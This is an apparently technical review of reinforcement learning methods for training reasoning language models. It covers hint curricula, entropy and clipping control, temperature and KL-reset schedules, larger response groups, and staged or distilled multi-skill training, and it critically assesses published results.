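1. They started with 220,000 mathematics problems that came with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A weaker model tried each problem 8 times, and they kept the 26,000 that it solved at most once.
2. They added the first 50% of the solution to each question as a hint, leaving out DeepSeek-R1's long exploratory reasoning.
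3. Nemotron-1.5B tried each hinted problem 8 times, and they kept those it solved at most 4 times.
4. They trained the model with GRPO for 100 steps, then cut the hints to 25%, filtered the problems again and trained for another 1,900 steps.

The reward still depends only on the final answer, and the model doesn't learn to reproduce the hint. None of the tests include hints. Besides the final answer that ordinary GRPO needs for each problem, QuestA needs a worked solution, which in this case came from a much stronger model.

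A hint helps by giving the model part of the solution, so it has to find only the rest. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It needs about 10,000 attempts to solve the whole problem, but only about 100 if the first half is given. Li and colleagues prove a similar result in a simplified setting, where solutions found with a hint directly update the model's answers to the original question. The real recipe updates the model on the hinted question, so the proof explains why the model succeeds sooner but not why it can still solve the problem without the hint.

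The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Training | Steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.1% |
| Same problems, no hints | 2,000 | 60.4% |
| 50% hints throughout | 2,000 | 60.3% |
| 50% hints, then 25% | 1,100 | 61.1% |
| 50% hints, then 25% | 2,000 | 63.3% |

Most of the 10-point gain came from reinforcement learning on the selected problems, which added 7.3 points without hints. The staged hints added another 2.8 points and matched the run without hints in just over half the steps. Keeping the hints at 50% gave no benefit over having none, so access to the solutions was not enough. But none of these runs used 25% hints from the start, so the benefit may come from shorter hints rather than the change between stages. Adding a final stage without hints brought no further gain.

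QuestA also only partly tests problems that the model never solves. Because a weaker model had selected the 26,000 problems, Nemotron-1.5B failed all 8 attempts on only 15% of them. That share fell to 12% with a 25% hint and to below 1% with a 50% hint. The hints therefore made the problems only slightly easier for most of the run.

### Hints without stages

*POPE* uses hints without reducing them over time. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions. After this training, the model could solve more of the hard problems without hints than it could after ordinary training or training with easier problems mixed in.

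Its success suggests that stages aren't essential if the model also practises without hints. QuestA's run with 50% hints throughout lacked that practice, which may be why it did no better than the run without hints.

Qu and colleagues also tested how the skill carries over from hinted to unhinted problems by telling the model to continue from the hint without restating or revisiting any of it. The model did better on hinted problems but worse on the unhinted versions. They conclude that going back over the hint helps the model connect the original question to the later steps it has learned to complete.

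### A curriculum on 128 unsolved problems

Zhu and Han used hints on the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote step-by-step solutions. Zhu and Han dropped the problems DeepSeek got wrong and kept the 128 with the shortest text. Without hints, 2.2% of groups of 8 responses contained a correct answer. The share rose to 34.0% when the hint was a quarter of the solution, 53.6% when it was half and 85.4% when it was all of it.

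They compared three ways of choosing the hint length. Mixture uses five lengths equally often, from no hint to the full solution. AdaBack adjusts a range of lengths for each problem, giving longer hints after failure and shorter ones after success. Their own method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), only ever lowers the maximum length.

If a solution has 8 steps, MFC at first reveals a random number of them from 0 to 8, so the model gets no hint one time in nine. If at least half the model's responses succeed with 3 steps revealed, the maximum drops to 3 and the chance of no hint rises to one in four. By the end of training, about 60% of training attempts with MFC had no hints, compared with 40% with AdaBack.

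The table shows average accuracy on nine tests. All the reinforcement learning runs had 1,200 steps.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Problems | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.8% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions | 128 | 39.8% | 3.0 |
| GRPO without hints | 2,000 | 44.3% | 7.5 |
| Mixture | 128 | 45.2% | 8.4 |
| AdaBack | 128 | 45.8% | 9.0 |
| MFC | 128 | 47.3% | 10.5 |

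Fine-tuning used the same solutions as the curricula, so imitating them does not by itself explain the curricula's larger gains. But fine-tuning took about 15 minutes on two processors, while a reinforcement learning run took about 90 hours on eight. A fairer baseline would fine-tune on the solutions and then apply GRPO, so that it had both the teacher's information and comparable compute. Qu and colleagues argue that this works badly with human-written solutions, because the model either memorizes them and stops exploring or, with less fine-tuning, becomes too erratic. Their argument may not apply to solutions written by another language model.

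The curricula's advantage over ordinary GRPO is much smaller, at 1.5 points for AdaBack and 3.0 for MFC. Nearly a third of MFC's lead comes from one test of 22 problems. The baseline used more problems but no solutions, and it trained far less on the hard ones. Over 1,200 steps, the model made 9,600 attempts at each of the curricula's 128 problems, about 16 times as many as with the baseline.

The comparison leaves out plain GRPO on those 128 problems, a baseline that would separate the effect of the hints from that of the extra practice. Plain GRPO would probably not have stalled completely, because if 2.2% of groups are informative, a batch of 128 contains about three. The results show that hints can get good performance from a small problem set, but not how much of the gain depends on the hints or on reducing them gradually.

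### Whether hints extend what a model can solve

A model's average score can rise just because it has become more reliable on problems it could already solve. To test for this, Zhu and Han gave each model 256 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems. The original model solved 57.8% of them at least once, compared with 60.0% after ordinary GRPO and 70.0% after MFC. MFC also led GRPO by 10 points on a smaller model. QuestA's advantage over training without hints also grew with the number of attempts. These results are good evidence that hints can help a model solve more problems within a large but fixed number of attempts, but not that it originally had no chance of solving them.

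*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports a similar gain across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, imitates 20 to 43 teacher solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, and then trains with GRPO on problems in a selected range of difficulty. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

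The ordinary reinforcement learning baseline never received the teacher's solutions, although it could have been fine-tuned on the same small set. Comparing the original model, the baseline and the full curriculum therefore can't separate the effect of staging from that of the teacher's information. Part of the gap also comes from a poor baseline run, in which ordinary training lowered Llama's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary training did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

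The paper's evaluation is also doubtful. It reports that Qwen3-8B has a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024 before training, whereas Li and colleagues cite an official score of 76.0% for a model of that name. The gap suggests a different version of the model, a short response limit or a problem reading its answers. In the last two cases, some of the gain could come from the model learning to finish or format its answers. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores, 63.9% and 46.1%, for the curriculum version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than Zhu and Han's that a curriculum extends the range of problems a model can solve.

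## Adjusting training settings during a run

Some additions to a recipe change its numerical settings during training, whereas curricula and hints change the problems the model sees. The main examples of changing settings come from Skywork-OR1 (He, Liu and colleagues), POLARIS, and three Nvidia recipes. The first Nvidia recipe is ProRL. ProRL-V2 continues training ProRL's model, and BroRL continues training ProRL-V2's.

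| Schedule | What triggers a change | What changes | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive entropy control (Skywork-OR1) | Entropy crosses a target | Weight of an entropy bonus | Entropy collapse |
| Rising temperature (POLARIS) | Responses become more alike | Sampling temperature | Too little exploration late in the run |
| Reference resets (ProRL, ProRL-V2) | Scores fall or stall, KL divergence spikes, or a set number of steps passes | Reference copy for the KL penalty | A penalty that blocks further learning |
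| Scheduled length penalty (ProRL-V2) | A set number of steps passes | Whether long responses lose reward | Needlessly long responses |
| More responses per problem (BroRL) | Scores stop rising | 16 responses become 512 | A plateau |

### Adaptive entropy control

An entropy bonus adds the entropy, multiplied by a weight α, to the quantity that training maximizes. This weight is hard to choose in advance. As noted earlier, constant weights of 0.0005 or more eventually made entropy rise sharply, but He, Liu and colleagues found that 0.0001 let it fall towards zero. The right weight also depends on the data. With α at 0.001 and all other settings the same, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

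Their controller therefore adjusts the weight at every step. It keeps a coefficient c, which starts at zero, and compares the current entropy e with a target of 0.2:

αₖ = cₖ if eₖ ≤ 0.2, otherwise 0

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + 0.005 if eₖ < 0.2, or cₖ − 0.005 if eₖ > 0.2

Here are three steps with invented entropies.

| Step | Entropy | c | α | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
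| 2 | 0.22 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |

At step 2 the bonus switches off because entropy is above the target, even though c is still positive. This cut-off is probably why the controller can use large weights safely. Its smallest positive weight, 0.005, is ten times the constant weight that made entropy rise sharply. The published formula has no floor at zero, so 100 early steps above the target would lower c to −0.5, and the next time entropy fell below the target, the bonus would reward lowering it further. Elsewhere the paper requires α to be non-negative, so a working version presumably stops c at zero.

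In the ablation, adding the controller to a run with four updates per batch prevented entropy collapse and raised accuracy. However, entropy remained unstable, and He, Liu and colleagues advise against using the controller with many updates per batch. They suspect that the entropy bonus raises the probability of many unsuitable tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary.

The controller may be unnecessary with one update per batch. A 7-billion-parameter run with one update per batch, a constant length limit and no controller averaged 57.7% on two AIME tests and a programming test. The released Skywork-OR1-7B, which used the controller and several length stages, averaged 57.5%. The two runs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the controller's effect, but a large benefit seems unlikely.

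### Reusing responses for several updates

Entropy collapsed and accuracy was worse when He, Liu and colleagues made two or four updates per batch instead of one. The collapse occurred whether they made the extra updates by splitting the batch of 64 problems into smaller portions or by going over the whole batch several times.

Smaller portions give noisier updates, which could also have caused the entropy collapse. To test this, the researchers trained with batches of 32 or 16 problems and one update per batch. Entropy did not collapse, and these runs eventually overtook the multi-update runs with portions of the same size. The more likely cause is therefore that later updates use responses from an older version of the model. Raising the batch size to 256 problems while keeping four updates per batch did not prevent the collapse.

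Extra updates per batch add little training time. A thousand steps took 116 hours with one update and 118 hours with four, because generating responses took more than three quarters of the time. The run with one update improved more slowly at first but ended with better performance. Controlling entropy matters more in training systems that generate responses while updating the model, because they can't avoid training on responses from older versions of it.

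### How the clipping limits move entropy

Clipping can be used to influence entropy without measuring it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two limits have opposite effects. For most positions in a response, one token has nearly all the probability. In one of the paper's runs, the share of positions where a single token had at least 90% of the probability rose from 78% before training to 92% after 360 steps. The limits seldom restrict such a token, so they mainly stop changes to its unlikely alternatives.

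Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, which gives an entropy of 0.20.

- If the unlikely token appears in a successful response, training raises its probability. An upper limit of 1.2 stops the push at 6%, where entropy is 0.23. Without the limit, the token might reach 8%, where entropy is 0.28.
- If it appears in a failed response, training lowers its probability. A lower limit of 0.8 stops the push at 4%, where entropy is 0.17. Without the limit, the token might fall to 2%, where entropy is 0.10.

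The upper clipping limit keeps entropy lower than it would otherwise be, and the lower limit keeps it higher. Park and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which one token dominates. They also tested the effect with random rewards, which carry no information about the problems. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy still fell because the upper limit had the stronger effect. In a more direct test, they copied a model and its optimizer after one update and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper limit lowered entropy by more than twice as much as the lower limit raised it.

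With real rewards, entropy fell even without an upper clipping limit, because training also lowers entropy by suppressing wrong lines of reasoning. Park and colleagues then measured how each setting affected accuracy by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times per setting and averaging its scores on four mathematics tests.

| Clipping | Pass@32 | Average accuracy of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 53.5% | 38.0% |
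| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit raised the share of problems the model solved within 32 attempts (pass@32) by 5 points but hardly changed its average accuracy. The gain is a little over twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not certain. In a separate sweep of 15 clipping settings on a smaller model, higher entropy was also associated with higher pass@32 but showed no clear relation to average accuracy.

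These findings explain why a fixed clip-higher setting may replace an active controller. Clip-higher lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, but only if they appeared in above-average responses, whereas an entropy bonus favours unlikely tokens whether or not they are useful. He, Liu and colleagues tried clip-higher on the four-update run they had used to test their controller. Upper limits of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented the collapse and improved accuracy. At 1.28, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve.

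He, Qu and colleagues kept the upper clipping limit at 1.28 throughout their simple recipe, also with four updates per batch, and saw no such rise in entropy. Late in a run of more than 4,000 steps, entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 without a lasting trend. A fixed limit can be enough, but the right value depends on the model and data. The limit has no effect with one update per batch, because clipping never acts in that case.

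In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) compared plain GRPO with three remedies: clip-higher, a small KL penalty and a controller modelled on Skywork-OR1's. All three slowed the collapse in entropy. They chose to combine clip-higher with the KL penalty because the controller needed a carefully set entropy target. When they also tightened the lower clipping limit from 0.8 to 0.9, entropy rose, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts, but the model learned less well, so higher entropy is not a benefit in itself.

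### Raising the sampling temperature

To choose a token, the software turns the model's score z for each candidate into a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1 have 97.5% and 2.5% at T = 0.6, and about 83% and 17% at T = 1.4. A higher temperature makes responses more varied, but if it is too high, they contain many errors.

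*POLARIS* (An, Xie and colleagues) raises the sampling temperature as training makes responses more alike. The researchers measure variety as the share of four-word sequences in a model's responses that are distinct. They start training at the temperature where accuracy just begins to fall, and after each stage they choose a higher temperature that restores the earlier variety. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was stable between 0.6 and 1.4, slightly lower up to 1.55, and then collapsed, so its three training stages used 1.4, 1.45 and 1.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.1.

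An, Xie and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant temperature and report that rising temperatures gave better training and longer responses, but they don't state the size of the gain. The 4-billion-parameter model ended with scores of 81.2% on AIME 2024 and 79.4% on AIME 2025. These scores don't isolate the effect of temperature, because the researchers also raised the model's length limit from 40,000 tokens to 48,000 and then 52,000, and after each stage they removed problems that the model had mastered.

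POLARIS also has two methods for dealing with zero-variance groups. If all 8 responses to a problem fail, the software can replace one of them with a correct response saved from an earlier pass through the data. An and colleagues report that the saved responses speed up training, but give no scores from a run without them. The software also replaces zero-variance groups with copies of informative groups from the same batch. This needs no extra responses, but it only gives the copied groups more weight.

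There is better evidence for choosing a high enough temperature than for changing it during a run. He, Liu and colleagues trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model in two runs, one at a constant temperature of 0.6 and the other at 1.0. Both runs used 64 problems per step, 16 responses per problem, two updates per batch and the entropy controller. The run at 0.6 learned more slowly, as measured on AIME 2025 with 8 attempts per problem and the same test temperature for both models.

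*Scaling Up RL* found that a high sampling temperature worked better than a low one both early in a long run and near the end, when the model was already strong. In the early comparison, reward and AIME accuracy soon deteriorated at a temperature of 0.6, while at 1.2 they started lower but kept improving. One constant setting therefore worked for both phases, though the experiment didn't test raising the temperature during the run. The high temperature delayed the fall in entropy but didn't prevent it.

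Two papers from 2026 replace hand-set schedules with learned ones. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the temperature from a list of candidates. After each batch, the method calculates how likely each response would have been at every candidate temperature and divides the response's advantage among the candidates accordingly. For example, a correct response with an advantage of +1.73 and weights of 0.3 for T = 1.0 and 0.7 for T = 1.2 adds 0.52 to the first temperature's score and 1.21 to the second's. Failed responses lower the scores in the same way. The method then draws the next temperature with probabilities based on a moving average of these scores. It needs no extra generation because it scores every candidate from the same responses. The paper reports better results on five mathematics tests than with fixed or hand-set temperatures.

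*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) has the model learn a temperature for each token. It argues that the best temperature depends on the position in the response, the problem, and the phase of training. If so, a schedule like POLARIS's, which sets one temperature for a whole stage, can adapt only to the phase of training.

*Not only where, But when* (2026) schedules credit instead of temperature, changing which parts of a response receive more credit as training proceeds. This kept entropy higher and improved scores compared with versions without a schedule. These papers are the best evidence that adaptive settings can beat fixed ones, but each tests one new method against its own baselines, and none shows that a long run with well-chosen fixed settings would fail.

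### Resetting the KL reference model

The KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference copy, so in a long run it can hold back useful changes. A reset replaces the reference with the current model, which brings the penalty back to zero. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 and would now raise it to 0.6. With the original reference, that last change increases the penalty from 0.19 to 0.29. After a reset, it increases the penalty from 0 to only 0.016. With resets, the penalty limits how far the model can move between one reset and the next, but not in total.

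*Scaling Up RL* describes the method in a run on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and training took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Liu, Diao and colleagues split it into eight successive runs, usually intervening when they saw a problem:

- Scores deteriorated at the end of run 1, so they reset the reference and continued with the same settings.
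- In run 3, after they had added instruction-following problems, the model began repeating answers without stopping. They penalized such responses in runs 4 and 5.
- When progress slowed, they raised the number of responses per problem from 16 to 32 for runs 6 and 7, with two more resets.
- In run 8, they returned to 16 responses and doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens.

The evidence for resets comes mainly from the end of run 1. When the researchers extended that run without a reset, its score on a programming test fell sharply, whereas scores kept improving after a reset. But the reset both replaced the reference and cleared the optimizer's running averages of past updates, so either change, or both, could have caused the improvement. The final model gained about 15 points on mathematics and 55 on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required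 answer format. These gains show that the whole recipe worked, but not that resets were necessary.

Dropping the penalty is simpler, and in He, Liu and colleagues' test, described earlier, it worked better than keeping a coefficient of 0.001. Resetting the reference at the start of that test's second stage would also have removed the pull towards the original, but they did not try this.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argue that dropping the penalty suits base models, while models that already reason well benefit from keeping it. That can't explain their disagreement with He, Liu and colleagues, since both groups started from models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. A more plausible explanation is the strength of the penalty, because Nvidia's coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of the other group's.

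### Scheduled length penalties

ProRL-V2 regularly resets the reference model and intermittently penalizes long responses. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present the resets as a remedy for spikes in KL divergence and the length penalty as a remedy for wordy responses. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that resets happen every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if KL divergence spikes or validation scores stall. Unlike the earlier recipe, ProRL-V2 keeps the optimizer's state when it resets the reference model.

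For a response of t tokens under a length limit of T, the length term is

η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(πt / T))

The software multiplies this term by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. If η_max is 0, η_min is −0.5 and the limit is 8,000 tokens, the term is −0.07 for a response of 2,000 tokens, −0.25 for 4,000 and −0.43 for 6,000. The penalty rises fastest around half the limit, while *DAPO*'s graded penalty affects only responses close to the limit.

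A typical cycle applies the length penalty for 100 updates and then leaves it out for 500. The penalty should make responses more concise, and the longer period without it should let the model write more where a problem needs it. The schedule follows the step count, so it applies the penalty even if responses are already short.

The only evidence for ProRL-V2's schedules is that the final model scored well. NVIDIA's model trained for 3,000 steps is more accurate than its predecessor at 2,000 steps, despite a shorter length limit in training. But it also had more training, and NVIDIA reports no run without the resets or the length penalty. Tests of constant length penalties give mixed results. *DAPO* gained three points from one, while He, Qu and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty lowered entropy and accuracy. Neither tested whether switching the penalty off for most of the run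 avoids that harm.

### Raising the number of responses to 512

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the ProRL-V2 model after 3,000 steps, when its scores had levelled off. One run used 16 responses per problem and another used 512, both on the same 64 processors.

| Responses per problem | Extra steps | Responses written | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
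| Starting model | | | | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

After a similar total number of responses, the run with 512 responses per problem scored 0.6 points higher on mathematics and programming and 1.3 points higher on puzzles. It also took less time, because generating many responses to the same problem uses the processors more efficiently. Generation was twice as fast, and the whole run handled about 1.5 times as many responses per hour.

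Larger groups help when correct answers are rare. At a success rate of 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 are informative, compared with 99% of groups of 512. With larger groups, the share of responses that survived dynamic sampling rose from 41% to 62%. Liu, Lu and colleagues also analyse a simplified single update, in which sampled tokens always help to increase the total probability of correct tokens, but changes to unsampled tokens can reduce that total. For a token with probability p, the expected size of the unsampled contribution is p²(1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks as the number of samples N grows.

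BroRL's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling more responses per problem. The run with 512 responses per problem used 128 problems per step instead of 512, which made its total batch eight times as large. The researchers also raised the learning rate. In the ScaleRL study, larger batches raised the performance ceiling, while changing the group size (the number of responses per problem) within a fixed batch made little difference. The larger batch could therefore account for much of BroRL's gain. The BroRL researchers acknowledge that they tested no group sizes between 16 and 512.

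In a statistical test on more than 10,000 problems, the run with 512 responses led by 0.33 percentage points after about 140 hours (p < 0.000001). The gap between these two models is therefore very unlikely to be due to the choice of test problems. But there was only one run of each kind, so the test can't show whether another pair of training runs would give the same result.

### Whether long runs need schedules

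He, Qu and colleagues suggest that many schedules compensate for problems caused by other design choices. The best evidence is from entropy control and reference resets. Making one update per batch prevented the entropy collapse that Skywork-OR1's controller was meant to fix, and a recipe without a KL penalty has no reference model to reset. Their own run also improved steadily for more than 4,000 steps with fixed settings.

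But that run covered only mathematics, and its 4,380 steps used about 9 million responses. ProRL-V2's first 3,000 steps used at least 12 million, on five kinds of task. Some of the failures in Nvidia's earlier run appeared outside mathematics. The deterioration at the end of run 1 showed up in programming, and the endless repetition began after the researchers added instruction-following problems. He, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might need additional techniques, and did not test temperature schedules or resets.

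Nvidia's results don't establish the opposite claim either, because its long runs already combined a KL penalty, several updates per batch and dynamic sampling. Extending such a run without a reset shows that this recipe can break down, but not that a simpler one would on the same tasks. He, Qu and colleagues recommend adding a technique only after a simple run has demonstrably failed. Liu, Diao and colleagues similarly made their early interventions after seeing scores fall or responses grow too long. ProRL-V2's regular resets and length penalties are harder to justify, because they apply whether or not anything has gone wrong.

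## Separate training stages for separate skills

A general-purpose model has to write working programs, use tools, follow detailed instructions and hold a conversation, as well as do mathematics. The stages in earlier sections, which lengthen responses, raise difficulty or shorten hints, are all meant to improve one skill. Developers of general-purpose models also use stages to organise training for many skills, which differ in their rewards and in the compute they need.

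Responses take longer to score for some skills than for others. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one almost instantly, but it has to run code to test it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming stage in which testing the 2,048 programs from one training step takes 427 seconds on 384 processor cores. If a batch mixed mathematics with programming, the model could not update on the mathematics responses until those tests finished.

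### DeepSeek-R1's alternating stages

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions. It learned to reason well, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek-R1 therefore alternates fine-tuning with reinforcement learning:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to mathematics, programming, science and logic, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
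3. Have the resulting model write many responses, keep about 600,000 good ones, add about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tune the base model on all of them.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, with verifiable rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Step 3 starts again from the base model, using the responses from step 2 but not its parameters. The stages separate kinds of training signal more than subjects. *Nemotron-Cascade* points out that DeepSeek-R1 blends all its reasoning subjects in joint reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's success suggests that a model of this size can learn to reason without the fine-tuning stages, which most clearly helped by making the model usable.

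### One domain after another

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* separates the subjects as well. After fine-tuning, its 8- and 14-billion-parameter models go through reinforcement learning on human preferences, instruction-following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair, in that order. The preference stage uses a learned reward model and comes first because it makes responses shorter and less repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning under a length limit. Each stage has its own length limit and settings. Over the five stages, the smaller model's score rose from 72.8% to 80.1% on AIME 2025 and from 56.7% to 71.1% on a set of recent programming problems.

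The successor model has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token, and its stages come in a different order:

- Instruction-following, for about 180 steps.
- A mixture of multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output, for about 70 steps.
- Distillation from earlier versions of the model, for about 40 to 50 steps.
- Human preferences, for about 30 steps.
- Long inputs, for about 30 steps.
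- Competitive programming, then software repair.

In the original cascade, the preference stage lowered instruction-following scores, so it made sense to train instruction-following afterwards. Yang, Liu and colleagues moved instruction-following to the front because training it lowered human-preference scores, while their new preference stage hardly affected instruction-following. They conclude that the best order depends on the model. They also dropped the separate mathematics stage after better fine-tuning data had made the starting model strong in mathematics.

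Each stage uses a fairly simple recipe, with one update per batch, no entropy bonus and, outside the preference stage, no KL penalty. The researchers didn't always separate tasks. They mixed three kinds in the second stage because response lengths and scoring times were similar and no test score fell. But when they mixed other tasks into the long-input stage, scores on unrelated tests dropped.

### Training specialists and merging them

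Other developers train a separate copy of the model for each skill and then merge these specialists into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming, tool-using agents and instruction-following. Each is fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical blog post, reports more than ten of them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, describes seven, six trained with GRPO and one, for software engineering, trained only by fine-tuning.

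*Motif 3* groups 13 kinds of automatically scored task into six training runs. It doesn't train one model on all 13 because scoring times and the spread of rewards differ too much, and because a failure in one task could disrupt the others. For example, a tool-use task gives a reward of 1 or 0 after up to 100 turns of interaction. A question-answering task gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. Conversation in Korean can earn up to 1.5, depending on the length of the response.

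The merging method is on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from its own responses while a teacher scores every token. One step works as follows:

1. The software draws a prompt and selects the specialist for that kind of task as the teacher.
2. The student writes a response.
3. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
4. Each token gets its own advantage, a = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
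5. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. If the student generates the first token, that token's advantage is log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59. If it generates the second, the advantage is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The average advantage is −0.51. The negative of this average is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which is zero only when their probabilities agree. Training therefore pulls the student towards the teacher at every position.

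On-policy distillation gives each token its own advantage, whereas GRPO would give all 4,000 tokens of a response the same one. The teacher scores the text that the student produces, including its mistakes, so the student gets guidance on how to continue after them. It would not get this guidance from imitating responses that the specialists had written.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* and *Motif 3* compute the advantage only for the token that the student generated. *Solar Open 2* computes the full average over all 196,608 tokens in its vocabulary, which removes the noise from drawing one token at random. A direct implementation would need about 26 gigabytes for one small batch, so the teacher sends an internal representation that is 48 times smaller, and the student's software reconstructs the probabilities a piece at a time. Storing twelve teachers is also a problem, so *Solar Open 2* keeps one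 on the graphics processors and copies of all twelve in ordinary memory. None of the three reports compares the full average with the single-token calculation.

Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 use no reward during merging, so they need neither known answers nor groups of responses to compare. The student generates only one response per prompt. With the same amount of generation, GRPO at 16 responses per prompt would cover a sixteenth as many prompts. But without a reward, the student has no incentive to do better than its teachers. The Upstage team accepts this drawback because the goal of the final stage is to match twelve strong specialists.

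### How efficient the merging is

Yang, Liu and colleagues compared distillation against further reinforcement learning, starting both from the same model. The table shows scores on the two parts of ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges the quality of responses.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on preferences | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
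| Reinforcement learning on preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached the same creative writing score in a third as many steps and did better on hard prompts. The difference in responses may be larger, because distillation used 512 per step, while the recipe's own preference stage uses 2,048. If the comparison run also used 2,048, it needed about 328,000 responses, compared with about 27,000 for distillation.

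These figures leave out the training of the teacher, which had gone through reinforcement learning on preferences. The table therefore shows that distillation is an efficient way to transfer a skill from a model that already has it, but not that it develops new skills efficiently. The other two teachers needed no extra training. One was a version of the model saved after the earlier stages, and the other, used for mathematics, was the fine-tuned model from before any reinforcement learning.

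That choice of mathematics teacher shows that distillation serves to restore ability lost in earlier stages, which can shorten the model's reasoning and weaken its mathematics. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. A one-point difference on 30 problems is weak evidence that distillation is better.

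The reports on Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 don't include a mixed or sequential run from the same starting model. Both models score well against others of similar size, but they differ from those models in architecture, data and pretraining. Their results show that training specialists and merging them works at large scale, but they don't show whether it works better than training one model on all the skills.

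### Six orders against one mixture

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared sequential with mixed training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science and logic, either one domain at a time, in all six possible orders, or with the three mixed together. The science questions are multiple-choice, and the logic problems are the knights-and-knaves puzzles described earlier.

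| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6% | 35.9% | 83.0% | 67.1% |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8% | 38.0% | 75.9% | 65.6% |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0% | 29.3% | 81.7% | 62.7% |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0% | 30.4% | 76.2% | 61.5% |
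| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| A separate model for each | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |

(The paper prints 70.0% as the average for the best order, but the three scores it lists average 69.3%.)

The best and worst orders are 13 points apart, and all three orders with mathematics before science beat all three with science first. The mixture has the highest average. When the researchers replaced logic with a collection of puzzles, the mixture again scored highest, at 47.7%, against 47.0% for the best order and 41.4% for the worst.

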